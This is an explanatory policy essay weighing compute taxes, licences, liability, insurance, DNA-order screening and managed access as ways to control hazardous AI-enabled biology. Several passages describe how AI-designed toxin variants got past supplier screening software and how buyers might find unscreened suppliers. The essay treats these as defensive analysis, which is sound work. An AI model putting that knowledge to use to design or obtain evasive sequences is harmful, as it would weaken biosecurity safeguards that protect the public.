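Suppose laboratories want to train models on a hazardous kind of viral data. Officials think the tenth most valuable run is worth $20 million to its laboratory and each run after it is worth $1 million less than the one before, but they could be wrong by $5 million in either direction. The first five runs do no harm. The sixth does $4 million of harm, and each later run does $4 million more than the one before, so the tenth does $20 million.

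Officials can issue ten licences or charge a tax of $20 million a run. If they guess the value of the runs correctly, either policy leads to ten runs. If each run is worth $5 million more than expected, laboratories will pay the tax on 15 runs, although only 11 are worth the harm they do. If each is worth $5 million less, they will pay for only five, although nine are worth the harm. With licences, there are ten runs in both cases. The second row of the table differs only in how quickly harm rises, and the tenth run still does $20 million of harm.

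| Extra harm from each further run | Best number of runs | Average loss with ten licences | Average loss with a $20 million tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 9 or 11 | $2.5 million | $40 million |
| $0.25 million | 6 or 14 | $10 million | $0.6 million |

When harm rises steeply, a wrong number of runs is expensive, so it pays to fix the number. When harm rises gently, the number matters less, and officials do better to leave it to the laboratories, which know what their runs are worth. Weitzman's general result, in the terms of this example, is

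advantage of the tax = s² × (v − h) ÷ (2v²)

Here s is the typical size of the officials' error, v is how fast the value falls from one run to the next, and h is how fast the harm rises. In the top row, s is 5, v is 1 and h is 4, so the tax does $37.5 million worse than the licences. The tax does better than the licences when v is larger than h.

Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come.

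A tax does better when there are many independent producers, because those that value the activity most will pay and the rest will drop out. This favours a tax on biological models, because hundreds of university groups make them. However, Weitzman also found that the case for a limit is stronger if the activity tends to be most valuable when it is most harmful. A new method that made protein models much better at design could easily make them both more useful and more dangerous. Laboratories would then be most willing to pay the tax when officials most wanted them to stop.

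Catastrophic risk also may not rise steeply with the number of models. If each release adds a separate one-in-a-million chance of disaster, ten releases add almost exactly ten in a million. Expected harm then rises in a straight line, and Weitzman's test favours a tax. Risk is more likely to rise steeply with what a single model can do, for example if designs that had always failed in the laboratory start to work. That is a reason to limit capabilities, but it gives little reason to limit the number of models or FLOP.

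Tradable licences could combine a fixed limit with some of a tax's flexibility, since a laboratory with a weak project could sell its licence to one with a better project. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses such a market as a way to make AI more efficient, and mentions a tax on each company's FLOP as another option. Trading is riskier in biology because a group that studies plant viruses could sell its licence to one that studies human viruses, which would increase the danger without changing the number of runs. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

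### The first release and the tenth

Each further release of a similar model may also add less harm. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal for a data tax argued that the first company to train a new generation of model creates a large risk by advancing the frontier, while companies that follow with similar models add less. The harm done by motorists, by contrast, grows roughly in proportion to their number.

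This can leave a government with no good price. Suppose ten developers would each gain $15 million by releasing similar models. As in the earlier example of a charge on open releases, the first release adds $32 million of expected harm and each later one adds $2 million. The ten releases would bring $150 million in gains and $50 million in expected harm, so allowing them all is better than stopping them all. But if each developer has to pay for the harm its release adds, none will go first, because it would pay $32 million to gain $15 million.

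Charging each developer $5 million would cover the harm and let all ten go ahead. But if only two developers were interested, the same charge would allow $34 million of harm for $30 million of gains. Weitzman warns of this kind of failure in a footnote, saying that without the usual assumptions about the shape of costs and benefits, there may be no price that leads to the right amount.

The commenter suggested a levy tied to the state of the art. For example, it could apply to any model with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading model, in proportion to how far the model exceeded that threshold. This levy would miss biological models such as Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters. Even if the leading model were GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model with 753 billion parameters, the threshold would be 226 billion. The law would need a separate frontier for biological models, and officials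 would have to decide which models belonged to it.

A licence suits this pattern better than a levy. Officials could examine the first model with a new capability and apply a low charge, or none, to the ones that follow. This approach assumes that the first release does most of the damage, which the commenter called an intuition. If the first model needs a server with eight expensive chips and the tenth runs without safeguards on a laptop, the tenth could easily do more damage.

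### Not knowing the right rate

If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million, so a corrective tax on the release would be $1 million. The damage figure is uncertain, but the probability is usually much more uncertain. These three estimates of the probability span a factor of a thousand.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Charge per release |
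|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |

A developer who expects to gain $5 million from a release would pay either of the first two charges but abandon the project at the third. Averaging the estimates does not settle which charge to use. If three experts each believed one row of the table, the average charge would be about $34 million, almost all of it due to the most worried expert, while the median would be $1 million. If a government averages expert opinion, adding one very pessimistic expert to the panel could therefore turn a modest tax into a ban.

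Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of catastrophic AI risks as "inherently speculative". They note that a government can deliberately set a tax too low, which limits the damage to useful work and still raises money. But such a tax no longer makes developers pay for the risk they create.

The best reply is that setting a limit requires the same knowledge. Weitzman points out that finding the right quantity is just as hard as finding the right price. An official who refuses a licence to the developer with $5 million to gain has implicitly judged that the expected harm exceeds $5 million. Licensing leaves that judgement unstated, whereas setting a tax requires officials to give a figure that people can dispute.

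*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes putting a price on the risk of laboratory biology research, adding that price to the project's cost, and letting scientists judge whether the research is worth it. In 2012, researchers reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. The US government later commissioned the company Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks and benefits of such work. Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents numerically by considering each step from an escape to a global outbreak, but could describe the benefits only in words, which is why the proposal prices only the risk.

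This method is less reliable for AI models than for laboratory accidents. Laboratories have records of past accidents, but deliberate misuse depends on the intentions and skills of unidentified people. Gryphon estimated some risks from malicious acts, but not the risks from misuse of the information that the research produced. Published model weights mostly pose that kind of risk.

### Attackers and publicly funded laboratories

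Someone planning an attack will not report a fine-tuning run to the tax authority, and would owe perhaps $24 if they did. An attacker will ignore a ban too, so both policies have to work through the honest developers whose models an attacker might use.

A ban and a tax affect those developers differently. Faivre and Cen report the objection that firms may treat a tax as a fee and continue as long as the activity is profitable. Corrective taxes are meant to work that way, and setting one slightly too low on an ordinary pollutant does little damage. With catastrophic misuse, the tax could be a hundred times too low, and the revenue would not undo the harm.

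A university laboratory could add the tax to its next grant application, and the government would end up paying itself. Farquhar and colleagues accept this but think the arrangement can still be useful. The public already pays when research goes wrong. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England through poorly maintained drains. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent.

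A risk charge would make whoever chooses the research pay that hidden cost out of their own budget. If a project needs $500,000 for staff and equipment and carries a $1 million risk charge, its funder has to think it is worth as much as three $500,000 projects that carry no charge. The government could raise the total research budget to keep science as a whole from shrinking, as long as it did not refund each project's charge.

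### Liability when the developer cannot pay

A government could instead wait for harm and make whoever caused it pay. Officials would then have to measure only the damage that occurred, without estimating its probability beforehand. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) explains why liability can give better incentives than a tax. The prospect of paying for a spill gives an oil tanker's owner a reason to strengthen the hull and train the crew, while a tax on each ton of oil carried does not. A tax on FLOP similarly gives a developer no reason to add safeguards.

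Liability fails when the harm is larger than the wealth of the person who caused it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose at most $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on their decisions:

expected payment = chance of harm × the smaller of (harm, assets)

Suppose a laboratory has $10 million in assets, and a $200,000 precaution would cut its yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it would reduce expected harm by $900,000 a year. But the laboratory cannot pay more than its assets, so it would save only $9,000 in expected payments and would probably do without the precaution. Shavell (2005) concludes that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and engage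 in the harmful activity too often.

The gap is much larger for catastrophes. If the laboratory's model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the laboratory's expected payment is $10. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $1 million, which the laboratory could afford. Shavell noted this advantage in 2010, writing that people can often pay a tax equal to the expected harm even when they could never pay for the actual harm.

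Liability also fails if nobody can trace the harm to its source. Shavell's recommendation is to make anyone who is successfully sued pay in full and to use a tax for the remainder:

tax = (1 − chance of a successful lawsuit) × expected harm

If the expected harm is $1 million and victims would win a lawsuit 20% of the time, the tax is $800,000. This assumes the developer could pay the damages. If the damages would bankrupt the developer, the tax should cover more of the expected harm, because the threat of a lawsuit has less effect.

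The 1986 paper discusses other remedies. A government could require minimum assets, but that would exclude people who could easily cover their expected harm. For example, a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage may have an expected harm of only $100,000. Courts could hold a parent company or other backer liable if it had money and could control the risky party. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, although prisons are expensive.

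Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. For the misuse of biological models, the second and third favour rules, because the responsible party might be unable to pay or might never be sued. Developers know their models better, but a government may know more about potential attackers. Only administrative cost clearly favours lawsuits, because inspectors would have to check many harmless laboratories, whereas a court acts only after something goes wrong.

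Shavell concludes that the law should directly restrict activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. But *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that rules fail to reduce risk appropriately when the regulator lacks knowledge, which is likely in a field as new as biological AI.

### Insurance for AI-enabled biology

Compulsory insurance can make a developer with few assets pay for large risks. The premium covers the whole expected harm, so the developer will not go ahead with a project that is not worth that cost. Few developers would buy such insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. In Shavell's $30,000 example, that part is 70% of the premium.

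Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see what precautions the developer takes, because it will then charge careful developers less. When the insurer cannot see those precautions, a fully insured developer in Shavell's model takes no care. An insurer could probably check whether a developer had removed hazardous sequences from the training data, but it would have more trouble judging how carefully staff decide who may use the model.

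Farquhar and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for accidents in dangerous research. Their precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which operators of US nuclear plants are liable even without negligence and must buy as much cover as the market offers. The Act's most recent version also requires them to jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond that. They do not have to set this money aside, so the whole industry might have to pay at once after a large claim.

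Insurers have not created a market for covering biological accidents. A pandemic could bankrupt even the largest insurer, and there are too few customers to justify the cost of modelling the risk. Farquhar and colleagues would cap the liability and, if necessary, subsidise the risk modelling, while leaving laboratories with a large enough share of each loss to keep them careful. Leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing some kinds of paper, which would extend the insurance requirement across borders.

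They consider insurance much less suitable for deliberate misuse. If terrorists used information from a published paper, courts might spend years deciding whether its authors were liable. For such cases, they prefer a charge that a public body sets in advance from its own risk assessment, so that nobody has to prove who caused what. Such a charge is close to a corrective tax, but it depends on a judgement about each type of research rather than on how much computation the research uses.

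AI makes responsibility harder to assign. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (October 2026), Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan describe projects in which one company supplies the model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment, and each knows only part of the risk. An infection can also spread to several countries, so it may be unclear which country's courts would hear the case and whose insurance would pay. The article calls on biosecurity specialists, insurers and lawyers to work on these questions together before an incident.

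Courts have begun to consider whether AI companies are responsible for harm, but the lawsuits the article lists concern suicides and a mass shooting, not biology. In one, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a claim that a chatbot had contributed to a teenager's death.

Liability for an engineered disease would also depend on finding out where it came from. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, has a chapter on attribution, which means tracing an attack to its source, and treats it as a form of deterrence.

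### What a tax can still do

A tax that does not deter dangerous work can still pay for monitoring it. Faivre and Cen report that the US Congress gave the standards agency NIST at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, which tests AI models. NIST asked for $73 million for 2027. At the example rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax on a training run of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP would raise that much, and the tax on Grok 4 would cover nearly seven years of funding at that level.

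A tax on developers of large language models could fund evaluations of small but dangerous biological models, whose own developers would owe very little tax. Tobacco companies similarly pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco. But Congress would have to reserve the revenue for these evaluations, or it could be spent on anything. An agency funded by the tax would also lose income whenever developers trained less, which might make it reluctant to stop a training run.

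Careless releases are easier to discourage than malicious ones. A research group may publish a model's weights simply because that is the custom in its field. If publishing the weights cost $50,000 and sharing the model with approved researchers cost nothing, some groups would share it with approved researchers instead. Creating that incentive would require a charge on releases rather than a tax on training compute.

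Taxes also produce records. Sammet and Wale would require developers to label each model with the amount and type of its training data, including data that earlier developers used. Operators of chip clusters, many of whom already record usage to bill customers, would have to keep logs for at least a year showing who trained which model and how much data passed through the system. Removing the logging function from a chip would count as serious tax evasion. As with registration at a zero rate, the records would mostly cover honest developers.

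### Combining a tax with a licence or a ban

A limit and a tax can each make up for errors in the other. In the first example, where harm rises steeply, suppose officials issue at most 11 licences and charge $16 million for each. If the runs are worth less than expected, nine laboratories will buy a licence. If they are worth more, 19 will want one, but only 11 will be available. Nine and 11 are the best numbers in the two cases. The combination works perfectly only because the example allows just two possible errors. Still, in general, the limit prevents the worst excess, and the tax discourages low-value projects when demand is low.

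Officials would still have to choose among the 19 applicants. They could auction the licences, which would favour the richest laboratories, or judge the projects themselves, which would take time and expertise.

A charge also corrects a weakness in ordinary safety rules. As Shavell points out, a party that obeys the rules need not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose a laboratory meets every condition of its licence, but its model still carries an expected harm of $400,000. If the project is worth $250,000 to the laboratory, it will go ahead under a licence alone, although society would be better off without it. A $400,000 charge on top of the licence would stop it.

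A ban may be better than a very high price for the most dangerous work. A $100 million charge would stop a university but might not stop a large technology company, and the same weights would be equally dangerous whichever of them published them. The government could ban publication of models with certain capabilities until independent testers had examined them. It could pay for the tests with revenue from an ordinary compute tax, which is all that other developers would owe.

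Under that arrangement, the tax would need no special rate for biology, so nobody would have to define a biological model for tax purposes. The ban would still need a definition of the prohibited capabilities, and somebody would have to decide which small models to test.

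## Screening DNA orders as an alternative to taxing models

A government can also act after a model is trained or released, when somebody tries to make a physical product from a design. Making a protein or virus designed on a computer requires its DNA, and many laboratories buy DNA from companies that build it to order. Those companies can check an order before they ship it.

### How a DNA supplier checks an order

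A customer sends a sequence to a DNA synthesis company and usually receives the finished DNA within days. Before making it, the company screens the order with software. As *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for review. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research is plausible. A private buyer with no laboratory probably has no good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, though a vaccine laboratory may.

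A DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing anything about the model behind the design. At the example rate, Evo 2's developer would owe about 170 times as much tax as the developer of the first Evo model, but a supplier would treat a dangerous design from either model the same way, as it would a dangerous sequence copied from a public database. Screening also covers cases where the training tax would be close to zero, such as undoing a protein model's filter or connecting an AI agent to an old model, because anyone who wants to make the resulting design still needs the DNA.

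Someone still has to decide which sequences are dangerous. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* notes that government databases are not organised by sequence, so the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, has worked on a shared database that lists dangerous sequences directly. Mistakes in such a database do much less harm than mistakes in a tax with large multipliers. A scientist who orders a harmless sequence listed by mistake has to answer some questions, whereas a developer may cancel a harmless model if a tax office wrongly applies a multiplier of 1,000 to it.

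Some threats don't involve a DNA supplier. The nerve agents in the drug-discovery experiment are ordinary chemicals that can be made without DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also points out that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without building it from scratch, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's reporting.

### Whether the software recognises AI-redesigned proteins

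Screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, so a design tool could defeat it by producing a protein that works like a toxin but has a different sequence. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested this by using open-source AI tools to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. They then ran the variants through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that they worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

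The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool caught only about 23% of them, according to Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Wittmann's team then spent ten months working discreetly with software makers and DNA suppliers on an update. The update went to suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

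Ticong puts average detection after the update at 72%, while the review *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* puts it at 97%. The lower figure apparently covers all the variants, and the higher one only those that the researchers thought most likely to work. The second group matters more, because a variant that doesn't work is no use to an attacker. Even at 97% detection, the software would miss 30 of every thousand plausible designs.

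Nobody knows how many of those 30 would do any harm. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that making the proteins would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins instead, suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software.

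In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the updated software could still recognise the variants from short pieces of their DNA. Two of the four tools remained reliable down to about 50 nucleotides. The other two did worse, but newer versions of them did better. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on pieces of 50 nucleotides.

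These results are encouraging, but they probably make the tools look somewhat better than they are. The team used only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught as whole sequences, so the test provides little evidence about variants that had escaped detection. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make the software or sell DNA.

A better design tool could eventually defeat this kind of software by producing working proteins that hardly resemble anything in the database. Wittmann and colleagues think current tools are largely unable to do this. They want software that judges a sequence by its predicted function instead of its resemblance to known sequences, but no such system is ready for use. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their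 function. A DNA supplier could look for the watermark, but only designs from cooperating developers would carry it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Screening of DNA orders in the United States began voluntarily, and the government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it relied mainly on suppliers to confirm that they did. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

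NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

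Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

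Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap in screening. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer in the US market. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation of this kind, partly because they now compete with firms that don't screen orders.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares policies in other countries. The table combines these policies with the American rules.

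| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued, with full effect from October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | Private buyers' suppliers as well | Not passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposal | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
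| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled |
| China | No national rule | Nobody | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

The EU proposal is the broadest of these because it applies no matter who funds the customer. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue.

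### Where orders go unscreened

According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 known companies worldwide supply synthetic DNA or RNA, and only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Many are in low- and middle-income countries whose governments have not yet considered screening.

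Companies that screen can also let a dangerous order through. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply the DNA the testers ordered. The industry disputed what the test showed.

The chance of stopping an order therefore depends on how many suppliers screen as well as on how good the software is:

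chance that an order gets through = 1 − (share of suppliers that screen × chance that screening catches the order)

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and their checks catch 90% of dangerous ones. These figures are close to the 2030 targets that *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would get a dangerous order filled 28% of the time. A buyer who could try three suppliers would succeed at least once 63% of the time, so it is very important that the first supplier to refuse the order also reports it. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time. For that reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave outsiders unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

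### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A *benchtop synthesiser* is a machine that lets a laboratory make DNA itself, so no supplier sees the order. The US health department already recommended that manufacturers build in a check for dangerous sequences and verify their customers, as ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains. The November 2026 policy makes this a condition of selling to federally funded laboratories. The machine must not start a job until a verified screening system authorises it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

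The policy leaves out machines that laboratories already own. It encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to buy back these machines or accept them as trade-ins. As with the pesticides that Danish farmers stockpiled, the problem should shrink as the old machines wear out.

### Screening compared with a tax on models

The table compares screening with an ordinary training-compute tax.

| | Training-compute tax | DNA screening |
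|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Everyone who trains a model above the exemption | DNA suppliers, machine manufacturers and some buyers |
| Cost | $15,000 for AlphaFold, $2.2 million for Evo 2 | About $1 an order in the example below |
| Small and foreign developers | Small ones owe little, and foreign ones may owe nothing | Neither has to do anything |
| After a failure | The model's weights stay in circulation | One order ships, and an update can protect later ones |

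The 700 or so DNA suppliers are fewer than the 1,196 recent biological models in Epoch AI's collection, and far fewer than the people who could fine-tune those models. Suppliers also need a delivery address for each order.

The cost of screening depends mostly on false alarms. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that also works on benchtop machines. Suppose a supplier screens 100,000 orders a year, the software flags 1% of them, and each flag takes $100 of staff time to resolve. The supplier spends $100,000 a year, or $1 an order. If the software flagged 10% of orders, the cost would be $10 an order, which would matter for cheap, short sequences. False alarms are a problem with simpler methods. The red-teaming review cites a study of BLAST, a widely used search tool, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly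 indicated similarity to a pathogen or toxin.

Almost all flagged orders come from honest scientists. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The figure is reassuring, but it excludes orders that Twist failed to recognise as dangerous and orders that went to companies with weaker checks.

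Screening works better than a tax against models developed abroad, because anyone who uses a foreign model still has to obtain DNA. Foreign suppliers have a reason to cooperate, because American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The present policy will probably achieve less, since it covers only purchases made with federal money.

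Screening DNA orders places the burden on small DNA suppliers instead of small model developers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily and might gain from rules that drive their rivals out of business. Free software and public standards would reduce that advantage.

A buyer who gets past screening still has to do the laboratory work, which is difficult even for experts. But suppliers use similar software, so one flaw can affect many of them at once, as the *Science* study showed.

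Screening gives developers no reason to make their models safer. A developer could publish a very dangerous design tool and leave DNA suppliers to deal with the consequences. Screening also needs money that the American policy does not provide. NIST has to write the standards, verify the screening systems and test them with simulated attacks, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will arrive in time. An ordinary compute tax could pay for this work.

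### Managed access to the riskiest models

Developers can also restrict who uses a model through *managed access*, which means keeping the weights on their own servers or sharing them only with people they have approved. The *Science* study's data and software are available on similar terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, decides which researchers have a legitimate need for them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said that no scientific publication had handled hazardous information in this way before.

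Managed access covers misuse that DNA screening would miss, such as the design of a protein too unusual for screening software to recognise. It also makes fine-tuning harder, because someone who can only send requests to Evo 2 on a server can't retrain it on the viruses that Arc left out of its training data unless the operator allows it.

Vetting users could be expensive and hold up research. If a tenth of Evo 2's roughly 188,000 downloads came from separate users and each background check cost $50, vetting them all would cost $940,000. That is less than half of Evo 2's tax at the ordinary rate, but it leaves out the cost of running the servers and the research that people would abandon while waiting for approval. Small laboratories without a well-known institution behind them would probably wait longest.

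Restricting only the riskiest tools would be far cheaper. But most of the tools in the highest band of the 2025 risk index were already fully open, so managed access could cover only their successors. Someone would also have to assess new tools before release, and foreign developers could still publish theirs.

For a model that is dangerous enough, managed access is still more useful than a high tax, because a rich developer could pay the tax and publish the weights anyway. Managed access lets the research continue and controls who can use the resulting model. DNA screening would then be a second check on approved users and on anyone who stole a copy or independently trained a similar model.

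### What can replace a checkpoint in cybersecurity

Cyberattacks have no step equivalent to ordering DNA, because an attacker who has found a flaw in a hospital's software can exploit it over the internet without buying anything that a supplier could inspect. Attempted cyberattacks are also much more common. James Diggans, Twist's head of biosecurity, contrasts the many people who try to break into computer systems with the number trying to misuse synthetic DNA, which "may be very close to zero".

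The closest substitute is to repair software flaws before attackers can use them. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If a developer gives software maintainers early access to a new closed model, the maintainers have roughly that long to find flaws before attackers can find them with a model they run themselves.

The time users take to install a repair matters as much as the time maintainers take to write it. Suppose maintainers need two months to repair a flaw. A hospital that installs the repair a month later is safe before open-weight models catch up, but one that takes a year is exposed for 7 to 10 months. Publishing the repair can increase the second hospital's risk, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw.

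Horvitz's team borrowed its approach to DNA screening from this kind of emergency response, and he imagines future screening updates arriving as routinely as Windows updates. The first update took ten months, which would be too slow for most software. Governments could speed up software repairs by paying maintainers to fix widely used free programs, or by requiring hospitals and power companies to install urgent fixes within a set time. Either measure would work as well against flaws found by a 3-billion-parameter model as against those found by a very large one.

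Fraud has something like a checkpoint, because the criminal needs the victim to send money. A company can require a phone call to a known number before any large transfer, and a bank can delay a payment to an unfamiliar account. These checks don't depend on whether a person, a small model or a large one wrote the email. A disinformation campaign has no shipment or payment to check, so the nearest checkpoint is the social network, which can limit automated accounts.
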